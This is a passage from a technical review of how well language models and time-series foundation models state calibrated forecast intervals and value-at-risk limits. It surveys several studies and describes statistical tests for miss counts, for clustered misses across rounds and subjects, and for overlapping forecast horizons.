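Pele and colleagues started their test in October 2021 because GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the model couldn't have learned the outcomes during training. They made no similar check for the later "Turbo" version of GPT-4 or for GPT-4o, and the training data of both probably include part of the test period. This overlap is unlikely to explain why these models failed, since a model that remembered the returns should have missed less often. But it would make a good result harder to interpret, so anyone who repeats the test with a newer model should use returns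 from after its training data ends.

All three models are now several generations old. The oldest had the best miss rates, so the study gives no reason to assume that newer models set better or worse limits.

More recent work uses newer models in value-at-risk calculations for other purposes. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025), GPT-5.6-luna generates hypothetical crises, which a separate program converts into portfolio losses. The scenario text affects the estimated value-at-risk through only one term, which contributes less than 0.6% of the total. Counting misses can't check these scenarios, because the crises may never happen.

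### Models trained on numbers instead of text

Time-series foundation models resemble language models, but their developers train them on large collections of number series, such as web traffic and electricity use. They can forecast a new series without further training. In *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting*, Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen (2024) tested Google's TimesFM on the S&P 100 index and 91 of its member stocks. Google had not used financial data to train the model.

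The test covered 2,268 trading days from January 2015 to September 2023, about four times as many as in most of the GPT records. Without further training, TimesFM provides quantiles only at 10%, 20%, ..., 90%, so the researchers could test this version only at the 10% level. They also trained it further (fine-tuned it) on returns from 2005 to 2014, and this version gave limits at 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%.

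The table shows how many of the 92 assets passed each test at the 5% level. If all the limits were correct, about 87 would pass each test. GAS is a conventional method that directly adjusts the limit after each day's return, and historical simulation uses the quantile of the last 512 returns as the limit.

| Method | 1% limits: Kupiec | 1%: joint | 1%: dynamic quantile | 10% limits: Kupiec | 10%: joint | 10%: dynamic quantile |
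|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, original | – | – | – | 24 | 28 | 10 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | 65 | 67 | 40 | 91 | 79 | 35 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned, new data every 63 days | 68 | 38 | 9 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| GAS | 56 | 61 | 43 | 81 | 74 | 61 |
| Historical simulation | 64 | 37 | 3 | 82 | 16 | 0 |

At the 10% level, fine-tuning raised the number of assets that passed Kupiec's test from 24 to 91. The original model's poor result is not very surprising, because its developers warn that they did not calibrate its quantiles after training.

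The third row shows why the order of misses matters. This version received new returns only every 63 trading days, so it couldn't respond to a crisis that began in between. At the 1% level, it passed Kupiec's test for more assets than the version with daily updates, but it passed the dynamic quantile test for only 9 assets instead of 40. Historical simulation, which also responds slowly, shows the same pattern.

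Goel and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model with daily updates as comparable to the conventional methods on the dynamic quantile test. That is fair at the 1% level, where the model passed for 40 assets and GAS for 43. At the 10% level, the model passed for 35 and GAS for 61, so the model's misses were more predictable. A market crash affects most of the 92 assets at once, so their results are not independent.

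Loss limits that adapt to turbulence depend on good volatility forecasts. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared nine foundation models with conventional ones on 50 shares, currencies and futures. Six of the nine did not beat a simple regression on the past day's, week's and month's volatility at any horizon, and the best beat it by only 1.6% for the next day. Several forecast lower volatility than the regression, which would make loss limits tighter. Brini tested only the volatility forecasts, not limits based on them.

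### Good calibration on average

Other research has found time-series foundation models fairly well calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them, including TimesFM, on six datasets such as product reviews, blood glucose and reported crimes. For each quantile from 10% to 90%, it measured the gap between that percentage and the share of outcomes that fell below the forecast, then averaged the gaps. On five datasets the foundation models' average gap was mostly about 5 percentage points or less, compared with 6 to 20 points for two older forecasting methods. On the sixth, monthly counts of US patents, the foundation models' average gap was between 15 and 26 points.

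Except on the patent data, the foundation models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident. Adler and colleagues think this is because these models, unlike language models, are directly rewarded for accurate quantiles during training.

This finding is compatible with the original TimesFM's failures on stocks, partly because the two studies use different standards. With 2,268 forecasts at the 10% level, a model passes Kupiec's test only if its miss rate is between 8.8% and 11.2%. A model whose miss rate is off by 3 percentage points would fail this test but look well calibrated on the scale used by Adler and colleagues. The datasets also differ, and the main results of *Beyond Accuracy* don't include quantiles as extreme as 1%.

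Averages can also understate calibration errors. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) examines 14 models on 55 datasets. The average calibration error was 40% larger when measured separately at each forecast horizon than when all forecasts were pooled, because pooling let errors at different horizons partly cancel out. One model, Sundial, was overconfident even on average, and its 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes.

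Errors can also cancel between high and low forecasts. When a model called Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Its overall calibration still looked good, because it made the opposite error when it predicted low pollution.

The study also tested a correction that replaces each nominal level with the one that had matched past outcomes. For the model Chronos-2, this raised the coverage of 90% intervals for Seattle traffic from 77% to 91%. But the correction is the same for every forecast, so it did little for the pollution forecasts, where part of the error depended on the size of the forecast. For Moirai-Small, that part fell only from 4.1 to 3.8 percentage points.

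## How well the intervals that language models state hold up

The value-at-risk backtests on language models used limits that researchers computed from sampled answers. Researchers who ask models to state a range have mostly measured its coverage, sometimes together with an interval score. Some of their questions ask for forecasts of outcomes that nobody knew when the model's training data ended. Others ask for estimates of existing facts, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Only forecasts produce a sequence of misses over time, because their outcomes become known one after another, but misses on estimates can still cluster by subject.

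### Ranges for future news

In an April 2026 paper, Qin and Andriushchenko tested the 90% intervals of 11 models on 1,000 questions whose answers appeared in the news between September 2025 and January 2026. The models' documented training data ended before September 2025. In the main experiment, each model could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 before giving a lower bound, a median and an upper bound.

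No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. The two lowest were open-weight models, GLM-4.7 with 62.7% and DeepSeek v3.2 with 61.5%.

Even the best result clearly fails Kupiec's test. Coverage of 79.1% means 209 misses in 1,000 questions, when a calibrated forecaster would have about 100. The statistic is

LR = 2 × [ 209 ln(0.209 / 0.10) + 791 ln(0.791 / 0.90) ] ≈ 104

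and the cutoff is 3.84. DeepSeek's 385 misses give a statistic of about 570. These counts are approximate, because some of the paper's coverage rates, such as 75.33% for GPT-5.4, are impossible with exactly 1,000 answers. But Gemini's miss rate would give a statistic of about 21 even with only 200 answers.

The cutoff also assumes that misses are independent, but misses on questions about the same few months of news can share a cause. This dependence is unlikely to change the result. At a given miss rate, the statistic is proportional to the number of forecasts, so Gemini would pass only if its 1,000 questions carried no more information than about 37 unrelated ones.

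Not all the questions are forecasts. One of the paper's three sample questions asks how much climate finance developed nations have agreed to provide each year by 2035. They agreed on $300 billion at a UN summit in November 2024, so a model could have learned the answer in training or looked it up. Such questions probably raise the measured coverage, and coverage may be lower for outcomes that were not yet known.

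### Large numbers, long searches and the wording of the prompt

Most models covered more than 80% of true answers between 1 and 10. For true answers above 100,000, most models covered less than 65% and several covered less than half. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models struggle with the scale of large quantities.

However, sorting questions by their true answers exaggerates this effect. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives the range "60,000 to 110,000" for many quantities. The answers above 100,000 include every miss on the high side but only a few of the hits, so coverage in that group looks poor even though the forecaster is calibrated. A fairer comparison would group the questions by something known in advance, such as the model's median.

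A similar problem affects the finding that models give wider ranges when their central estimates are further off. The paper divides both the width and the error by the true answer. Both ratios are large when the answer is much smaller than the forecast, so they would tend to rise together even if a model never adjusted its ranges to the question's difficulty.

Across all models, coverage fell from about 86% when a model used one round of searching to 65% when it used five. Each model controlled how often it searched, and Qin and Andriushchenko think the models searched more when a question was hard. This is plausible, since access to the search tool generally improved coverage, most of all for GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. Whatever the cause, if the number of searches predicts misses within a single model's record, that model lacks conditional coverage, because the number is known before the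 outcome. An evaluator could test for this by adding the number of searches to the predictors in Engle and Manganelli's regression.

More reasoning helped some models. The table shows coverage when the models received some background on each question but could not search.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
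| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

The gain of seven points for Opus 4.5 is substantial. The changes for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are small enough to be chance.

Naming the confidence level in the prompt made a similar difference. When the prompt asked for a 90% interval instead of just an interval, GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 68.2% to 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 67.0% to 73.6%. Their interval scores, computed on logarithms, improved by about a third. GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also widened their ranges when the requested level rose from 80% to 95%, but not by enough, and their coverage fell further short of the requested level at the higher levels.

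In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight models to predict how well four algorithms would recover cause-and-effect relations from 13 datasets. The models' ranges contained the algorithm's true average performance in only 15.9% of 1,664 comparisons. Seven of the eight models did worse than randomly drawn ranges, which contained it 36.5% of the time, although random ranges are often very wide. The models' ranges often missed, but the paper's description of its prompts mentions no confidence level to compare the coverage with, so we can't tell how much too narrow the ranges were.

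### Forecasting the effects of a business change

Newer models did much better in a test from November 2026. In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) asked ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, to predict what would happen if a bank changed how it ran its customer call center. All the runs took place on 30 and 31 October.

Siddiqui and Perera built a simulator from real call records from 1999 to 2003 and used it to generate 26 weeks of management reports for each of the 14 fictional banks. Every model then considered the same six to eight changes, such as removing two members of staff, offering to call customers back or introducing an AI voice agent. For each change, the model gave an estimate and an 80% interval for the effect on five outcomes, including the average wait and the share of callers who hang up. These are forecasts of simulated effects,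 which Siddiqui and Perera measured by replaying the same calls in the simulator with and without the change.

The leading forecasters' intervals covered 80% to 100% of the simulated effects. The intervals from two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, often covered only 11% to 50%. Siddiqui and Perera describe the leading forecasters' intervals as, if anything, wider than necessary, which is also a calibration error.

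The paper gives no miss counts, so Kupiec's test can't be applied. Each model gave about 1,000 intervals, but many depend on the same assumptions about the same bank. Some outcomes are also easy to predict. In one run, Astra's forecast of the staff cost of its own plan was within $215 of the simulated $305,970. If the assigned changes included many such outcomes, they would raise coverage without showing that a model's intervals are well calibrated for harder ones.

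On three effects, models from every developer made the same kind of mistake:

| Change | Outcome | Models' average forecasts | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance for staff | Time spent on each call | 9.0 to 12.6 seconds less | 8.6 seconds less |
| Callbacks | Average wait | 1.1 to 5.4 seconds less | 0.2 seconds less |
| AI voice agent | Share of customers calling again | 0.46 to 0.58 points more | 0.10 points more |

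Siddiqui and Perera suggest that exaggerated sales material may have misled the models, which could read or request it. They didn't test this by removing the material, and they acknowledge that it doesn't explain the last row well, because the extra calls are a drawback of the voice agent. The disagreement may also come from the simulator. Its call records are more than 20 years old, so the effects of AI tools come from published ranges and the researchers' own assumptions.

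The table shows errors in central estimates, and the paper doesn't report how many intervals missed because of them. But errors like these could make many models miss on the same question, and averaging the models' answers would not remove the error.

Siddiqui and Perera also tested 12 models on 33 real changes, about half of which involved software teams adopting AI coding tools. The changes had already happened, so the researchers disguised the organizations and excluded cases where a model seemed to know the result. Models that covered more of the simulated effects also tended to cover more of the real ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean the same order in both tests). The paper doesn't give the coverage rates for the real changes. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so it would be the same if every model's coverage of the real changes had been 30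 percentage points lower.

### Estimates of existing facts

The most extreme overconfidence comes from small models answering estimation puzzles. In October 2025, Epstein and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model on 500 puzzles from their FermiEval collection. (The Grok model is Grok-3-mini in the paper's text but a version of Grok 4 Fast in its results table.) On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time, so they missed about 35 times as often as they should have.

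Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed coverage. The table shows GPT-4o mini's coverage at three confidence levels, and the average interval scores of all three models before and after conformal correction, which widens every interval by an amount based on past errors.

| Nominal level | GPT-4o mini's coverage | Average interval score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 29.3 | 21.9 |
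| 95% | 59% | 59.5 | 43.0 |
| 99% | 64% | 292.7 | 118.8 |

The puzzles' format should have helped the models. The bounds and answers are whole powers of ten, so a calibrated forecaster who picks the narrowest range with at least a 90% chance of containing the answer will usually cover somewhat more than 90% of the answers.

The correction brought coverage close to every nominal level and improved the score by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level. It needed a separate set of 500 puzzles with known answers.

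#### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues propose that coverage is flat because a model has inferred a full distribution of possible answers but uses only a continuous section of it in each response. In their account, this section, the "perception tunnel", contains a fixed share β of the total probability, and its position varies at random between responses. The model reports the section's quantiles as its bounds, as if the section were the whole distribution.

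If the full distribution is correct, then

coverage = β × nominal level

Coverage cannot exceed β at any requested level. With β = 0.65, intervals at 90%, 95% and 99% would cover 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4% of answers. GPT-4o mini's actual coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%. These figures are roughly compatible with the predicted ones, since each has a standard error of about two points.

The hypothesis also implies a remedy: an evaluator can ask the same question many times, then take the 5% quantile of all the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of all the upper bounds. With β = 0.65, the lower bounds of 90% intervals are spread evenly between the 3.25% and 38.25% points of the full distribution. The 5% quantile of these bounds is 3.25% + 0.05 × 35% = 5%, which is where the lower bound should be. This works for any β, so the evaluator doesn't need to know it.

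The remedy depends on strong assumptions. The tunnel must be equally likely to start at any possible point, its position must be independent from one response to the next, and the model must calculate the quantiles perfectly. If the full distribution is wrong, asking repeatedly will still give the wrong bounds. The paper proves that the method works under these assumptions but reports no experiment with it.

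A simpler possible explanation for flat coverage is that the models ignore the requested level and always give much the same range. Asking the same question repeatedly could help distinguish the two explanations. Under the tunnel hypothesis, the bounds should vary a great deal between responses, so the hypothesis is wrong if they barely move. Not all models ignore the level, because the larger models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested did widen their ranges.

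Epstein and colleagues separately suggest that reasoning narrows a model's view, because the model follows one line of thought and neglects the others. If so, more reasoning should make ranges too narrow more often. In the news forecasts, it generally made them too narrow less often, although better central estimates could have offset any narrowing.

#### Both kinds of miscalibration in one benchmark

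Models can also give distributions that are too wide. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and Andreas tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 178 statistics that are unlikely to appear in any text, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The researchers calculated the answers from three databases on health, company finance and jobs. The models gave a probability distribution for each statistic instead of a range.

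In a normal distribution, 80% of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. For the best models, it took between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations to include 80% of the true values, depending on the subject. Renda and colleagues found the models overconfident on health and company finance but underconfident on jobs. Changing the system prompt, the temperature or the way of asking for the distribution had little effect.

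They also ran a binomial test, closely related to Kupiec's test, of how many true values fell in each quarter of the models' distributions. Too many fell in the lowest quarter, which means the models tended to guess too high. For company finance, too many also fell in the highest quarter, a sign of overconfidence.

These tests require the errors to be independent, which is doubtful here. All 61 finance statistics come from one database, and many describe overlapping groups of companies. A model that overestimates how much money start-ups raise will probably guess too high on many of these statistics.

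### When the model has the data

One simple check on a model's forecasts is whether they do better than past data alone. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for a share without naming the company. They asked for the expected return in the next month, along with a low value that the return had a 10% chance of falling below and a high value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The 500 cases came from 1926 to 2023, so the model was asked to forecast returns that were already known.

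GPT-4o's 80% intervals covered 69.3% of the 485 returns for which it gave a usable answer. Intervals between the 10% and 90% quantiles of the ten years of data would have covered 78.0%. The model had all the information it needed for well-calibrated intervals, but its own were narrower, averaging 21.1 percentage points wide compared with 24.8 for the quantile intervals.

Nearly all the excess misses were on one side. The miss counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages.

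| Bound | Expected misses | Actual misses | Kupiec's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 48.5 | 94 | 38.3 |
| Lower | 48.5 | 55 | 0.9 |

The lower bound passes easily, but the upper bound fails. Chen and colleagues explain that individual shares sometimes make very large gains, and GPT-4o underestimated how often. It did so even though its expected returns were too high, averaging 2.0% a month compared with 1.38% in the past data. Widening the ranges equally on both sides would therefore be the wrong correction. Four changes to the prompt, including a warning about human biases and an instruction to imagine a histogram of possible returns, left the upper bound too low.

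The good result for the lower bound is consistent with the failure of the risk limits that Pele and colleagues computed from GPT-4o's samples. Those were 1% limits on daily returns, and a model can estimate a 10% quantile well even if it estimates the losses on the worst days poorly.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which chief financial officers' 80% intervals contained the stock market's return only 36% of the time.

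#### Confidence intervals computed by a script

More capable models can write and run their own statistical analysis. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models a story and an artificial dataset and asked questions such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. Many of the datasets recorded important variables through several noisy measurements and gave exact values for only a small share of the rows. The researchers knew the true effects because they had generated the data.

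The answers included 2,231 usable 95% confidence intervals for such effects, but only 39% of them contained the true value. Coverage was 79% when the data had no measurement noise and 29% when the noise was most severe. The intervals from GPT-6 Astra, the best forecaster in Siddiqui and Perera's test, contained the true value 46% of the time.

The models usually computed these intervals with a script instead of judging the uncertainty directly. The script used a standard formula or a bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data. Both methods measure how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, but they don't automatically account for a bias that would appear in every sample, such as one caused by noisy measurements. The models are still responsible for choosing the method and reporting the result as a 95% interval, but the remedy may be better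 statistics rather than a more cautious model.

Leban and colleagues divide the 1,358 misses into three groups:

- In 72.5%, the estimate was acceptably close to the truth but the interval was too narrow. The typical interval would have had to be 2.7 times as wide.
- In 27.3%, the estimate itself was too far off. The typical interval would have had to be 7.1 times as wide.
- In 0.2%, the interval was off-center, meaning that the estimate was acceptable but the middle of the interval was not.

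The paper therefore describes the typical answer as a correct estimate with an overconfident interval, which is too generous because its standard for an acceptable estimate is loose when the true effect is small. In one dataset, the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate is only a seventh of the true effect, yet it counts as acceptable because the paper divides the error by one plus a measure of scale, which gives about 0.09, well under the limit of 0.25. Even an estimate with the wrong sign could have qualified. Some of the intervals described as too narrow were therefore centered too far from the true effect.

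### Whether the newest models are still overconfident

Qin and Andriushchenko concluded that every model they tested in early 2026 was systematically overconfident. Their evidence supports this well, but the conclusion may not hold for later models, because they found that newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company. Progress was uneven, however. For example, GPT-5.4 covered slightly more outcomes than GPT-5.1 (75.3% against 74.6%) but had a worse interval score.

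Both later studies tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The two models were among the top forecasters of simulated call centers, where the leaders' 80% intervals were wide enough or too wide. But in Leban and colleagues' study, every model's 95% intervals for effects contained the effect less than 95% of the time.

The difference in nominal level may explain part of this, since the news forecasts also fell further short at higher levels. The tasks also differ. A model that forecasts the effect of a staffing change can widen its range when the situation seems uncertain, while one that runs a standard formula may just report the result. Neither study varied the level and the task separately, so it isn't clear which matters more.

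A general claim that language models are overconfident is therefore out of date unless it specifies the models, the kind of question and the nominal level. Studies still find ranges that are too narrow more often than they find adequate coverage, including in recent models. The evidence of adequate coverage comes mainly from one simulated setting, whose simulator and scoring code are private. Testing GPT-6 Astra and its successors on new questions like Qin and Andriushchenko's would be more informative than either of the later studies, because the outcomes would be real and the results could be compared directly with those of earlier models.

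### Nothing on the order of misses

All these studies report averages over questions, which can't show whether misses cluster. Qin and Andriushchenko break down coverage by the size of the answer and the number of searches, but not by date or by the eight subject areas into which they sorted the questions. They also don't report whether the intervals for questions about the same event missed together. Siddiqui and Perera don't report whether a model that missed on one outcome at a bank also tended to miss on the others. Epstein and colleagues used puzzles that have no order in time, and they don't compare subjects.

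Chen and colleagues drew their cases at random from almost a century of data. One market crash is therefore less likely to have caused many of the misses, which is good for a test of coverage. But because the cases were drawn at random, the results can't show whether GPT-4o would miss for several months in a row.

The closest thing to evidence on joint misses comes from Leban and colleagues, who gave each model every task three times. When a model got a numerical answer badly wrong at least once, it did so all three times in 52% of cases. That share would have been about 6% if every numerical answer had failed independently at the average rate of about 34%. Most of these failures were missed intervals. In the dataset with the true effect of −0.121, all eight leading models missed on every run.

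The 2,231 intervals therefore contain much less information than their number suggests. They come from 12 models, each run three times on roughly 60 to 75 tasks. This clustering is within tasks, so it isn't evidence that a miss on one task makes a miss on another more likely.

Different models also seem to make the same errors. One sign is their shared mistakes about call centers. Another is that Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.67 to 0.74 between GPT-4o's predictions of whether the stock market would rise or fall and those of three other models. Models that agree this closely will probably miss together, but neither study counted how often they did.

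Qin and Andriushchenko's questions are the most promising place to look for clusters of misses. The questions have real outcomes and resolution dates spread over five months, and even the best model has about 209 misses that can be ordered by resolution date.

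## Adapting the tests to sets of forecasting questions

A bank sets one loss limit each day for the same kind of portfolio, and it learns the day's result before it sets the next limit. Sets of forecasting questions are much less regular. Qin and Andriushchenko's 1,000 news questions concern very different quantities. The models answered all of them from articles published by August 2025, and the outcomes then appeared over five months. Christoffersen's test requires forecasts to be in sequence, and these questions have no natural order.

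### Intervals issued at the same time

Suppose a model gives twenty 90% intervals on the same morning, for the prices of twenty goods that all travel through one canal. There is a 10% chance that the canal will close. If it stays open, all twenty prices will fall inside their intervals, and if it closes, all twenty will miss. Each interval has a 90% chance of a hit, given what anyone could know that morning, so every interval is correct. The expected number of misses is two, but the actual number will be either 0 or 20.

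Kupiec's test rejects this model whatever happens to the canal. If all twenty intervals miss, the statistic is 92.1. If none miss, it is 4.2, which is still above the cutoff of 3.84. The test assumes that misses are independent, but here either all the intervals miss or none do.

The model could not have avoided this by adjusting to earlier results, because it set the twentieth interval before the first outcome was available. Widening every interval enough to allow for a closure would raise coverage to 100%, which is too high for 90% intervals.

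A round is a set of forecasts that the model issues before it can know any of their outcomes. If the model gives another twenty intervals a month later, it can take the first round's outcomes into account, so each new interval should have a 10% chance of a miss whatever those outcomes were. Conditional coverage therefore rules out predictable changes in the miss rate between rounds, but it allows misses to cluster within a round.

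An evaluator can check this by comparing the miss rates of successive rounds. If Rₖ is the miss rate in round k and R̄ is the average over all rounds, the sum

A = Σ (Rₖ − R̄)(Rₖ₋₁ − R̄)

is large when bad rounds tend to follow bad rounds. To find out how large it would be by chance, the evaluator shuffles the rounds thousands of times and calculates A for each new order. The p-value is the share of orders, including the real one, in which A is at least as large as in the real record. This is a permutation test. It makes no assumption about how misses within a round are related, but it does assume that the rounds are similar in size and in the kinds of questions they contain.

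The test needs at least five rounds to reject at the 5% level. Four rounds have only 24 possible orders, and reversing an order doesn't change A, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/24, or about 8%. Even with 24 rounds, the test can detect only a fairly strong relationship, with a correlation of roughly 0.3 or more between successive miss rates.

By this definition, Qin and Andriushchenko's questions all belong to one round. If many of a model's misses came in November 2025, they might share a cause, but the model could not have adjusted its intervals in response to the misses in October. Testing whether it would have done so requires asking new questions every month and giving the model access to the latest news, because a language model's training usually ends before the test begins. Unlike a bank's risk model, which receives each day's return, a language model receives earlier outcomes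 only if the evaluator or a search tool provides them.

### Overlapping horizons

Forecasters often issue new intervals before the outcomes of earlier ones are known, so one surprise can make several intervals miss in a row, as with the two-year interest-rate forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts the petrol price three months ahead on the first day of every month, and the government unexpectedly raises fuel tax in late March. The January, February and March forecasts can all miss even if the model made no mistake, but by 1 April it could have known about the tax.

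*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) defines calibration in a way that allows for this. For forecasts made h periods ahead, each outcome's position in its forecast distribution must be unpredictable from the positions of outcomes already known when the forecast was issued. The definition places no condition on how the forecast relates to others that were still open at that time, so it guarantees independence only when h is 1.

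The simplest remedy is to split the record into h sequences. With a three-month horizon, one sequence contains the forecasts from January, April, July and October, another starts in February, and the last starts in March. Within each sequence, the forecaster knows the outcome of each forecast before issuing the next, so Christoffersen's test applies. To keep the overall false-alarm rate near 5%, the evaluator can run each of the three tests at a third of that level.

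This can leave far too few forecasts in each sequence. For example, five years of monthly forecasts made a year ahead would give 12 sequences of only five forecasts each. Short horizons are therefore much better for testing independence. If questions have different horizons, the evaluator should compare each forecast only with those whose questions had resolved before the model issued it.

#### Checking the record as it grows

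An ordinary p-value is valid only if the evaluator fixes the number of forecasts in advance. Because overlapping outcomes arrive a few at a time, an evaluator may want to rerun the test after each one. Someone who does this and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will reject far more than 5% of well-calibrated models.

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, avoid this problem with e-values, which work like bets against the forecaster. They apply them to whole forecast distributions, but the idea is easy to adapt to hits and misses. The evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each outcome, picks a rival miss rate q. A miss multiplies the money by q/p and a hit multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p), where p is the promised miss rate. If p is correct, the expected multiplier is

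p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1

so the bets make no money on average. The chance that the total will ever reach $20 is then at most 5%, however often the evaluator looks. With p = 10% and q = 20%, each miss doubles the money and each hit reduces it by 11%. Five misses at the start would turn $1 into $32, which is enough to reject the forecaster.

Multiplying the results of bets on intervals from the same round would exaggerate the evidence, because those bets are dependent. The evaluator can instead average the multipliers within each round. In the canal example, a closure would then double the money once instead of twenty times.

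When forecasts made h periods ahead have overlapping horizons, Grob and colleagues keep a separate total for each of the h sequences and average the highest value each total has reached. The cutoff then has to rise to e × ln(h) × 20 (e ≈ 2.72), or roughly 135 for forecasts made 12 months ahead.

They tested forecasts of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Calibration failed mainly in particular episodes. For example, one family of models was overconfident about US inflation during the global financial crisis and about euro-area inflation during the surge after the pandemic. Tests of the whole record often missed these failures, partly because opposite errors can cancel out.

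### Questions of unequal difficulty

A test can also find clusters of misses that result only from the order of the questions. Suppose a model gives 75% intervals for 100 geography questions and 100 economics questions. Each geography interval has a 5% chance of missing, each economics interval has a 45% chance, and all the misses are independent. The expected overall miss rate is 25%, which is correct for 75% intervals.

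If the evaluator puts the economics questions after the geography questions, the expected counts of consecutive pairs are as follows (using 100 pairs per subject for simplicity):

| Pair | Geography | Economics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, then hit | 90.25 | 30.25 | 120.5 |
| Hit, then miss | 4.75 | 24.75 | 29.5 |
| Miss, then hit | 4.75 | 24.75 | 29.5 |
| Miss, then miss | 0.25 | 20.25 | 20.5 |

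The miss rate is 19.7% after a hit and 41% after a miss, which gives an independence statistic of about 8.5, well above the cutoff of 3.84. The rates differ because a miss suggests that the list has reached the economics questions, where misses are more common, not because one miss makes another more likely. If the evaluator alternates the two subjects, the statistic is about 10.6, but a miss is now less likely after a miss than after a hit, because a miss usually means that the next question is about geography.

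The model does have a fault, because it had access to the subject of every question and still gave economics ranges that were too narrow. Kupiec's test detects this easily when run on each subject separately, with statistics of 28.8 for geography and 18.8 for economics. The independence test also detects the fault, but its result looks like a problem with the timing of misses.

#### Adjacent misses in prediction markets

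Xi, Moallemi and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Volatility in Prediction Markets*, using data from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. They used statistical models, not language models, to produce 95% intervals for each contract's price an hour later. This gave about 6.8 million forecasts for some 41,000 contracts, and the intervals missed much more often for some contracts than for others.

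Their remedy is to compare each contract only with itself. If a contract has N hours of forecasts, K misses and L pairs of consecutive hours, then placing its misses at random would on average produce

L × K(K − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

pairs of adjacent misses. A contract with five misses in 50 consecutive hours should have 0.4 such pairs. Xi and colleagues subtract this expected number from the actual number, add up the differences over all contracts and divide by the total number of pairs. A contract that misses often has a high expected number too, so differences between contracts no longer look like clustering.

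The table compares this measure with Christoffersen's test on the pooled data. ARCH estimates volatility from the last price change alone. The "market model" uses the contract's price, time to expiry and trading activity.

| Intervals based on | Miss rate after a hit | Miss rate after a miss | Pooled independence statistic | Excess adjacent misses per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH | 1.1% | 12.2% | 14,556 | −0.11 |
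| GARCH | 0.7% | 7.4% | 5,270 | +0.19 |
| Market model | 5.0% | 22.1% | 66,653 | +4.24 |
| Market model with ARCH | 6.4% | 6.5% | 3.5 | −3.99 |
| Market model with GARCH | 3.5% | 4.2% | 127 | −0.76 |

The pooled test can produce both false rejections and false passes. It overwhelmingly rejects the ARCH intervals, even though their misses are slightly less clustered within contracts than expected by chance. It also passes the market model with ARCH, whose misses are clearly too spread out within contracts.

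Xi and colleagues attribute the pooled gaps for ARCH and GARCH entirely to differences between contracts. This is right for ARCH but seems too strong for GARCH. The GARCH miss rates in the table imply an excess of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 adjacent misses per 1,000 pairs, and 0.19 remains after the correction, so about a third of the apparent clustering was real. The GARCH intervals also covered 99% of hours instead of 95%, so there were few misses to cluster.

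#### A permutation test for question sets

An evaluator can apply the same idea to forecasting questions by treating each subject like a contract. In the example above, chance would produce an average of 0.2 adjacent pairs from 5 misses among 100 geography questions, and 19.8 from 45 misses among 100 economics questions. The record has about 20 pairs, which matches the total expected by chance. If the evaluator had pooled the subjects, the expected number would have been only about 12.

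The evaluator randomly shuffles the misses among the questions within each subject several thousand times, keeping the number of misses in each subject fixed. The p-value is the share of all records, shuffled and real, with at least as many adjacent misses as the real one. This also avoids the chi-squared approximation.

Shuffling individual questions is appropriate only if the model answered them one at a time and knew each outcome before the next question. When questions come in rounds, shuffling them individually would separate misses that legitimately fell in the same round. The evaluator should instead calculate how far each subject's miss rate in each round is from that subject's average, multiply each subject's difference in one round by its difference in the next, and add up the products. Shuffling whole rounds, keeping each round's subjects together, then shows how large the sum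 would be by chance.

The evaluator has to define the subjects before seeing any outcomes. Otherwise, they could make almost any cluster disappear by putting all of its questions in a separate subject. Very small subjects are also unhelpful because they leave little to shuffle.

### How many independent forecasts a benchmark contains

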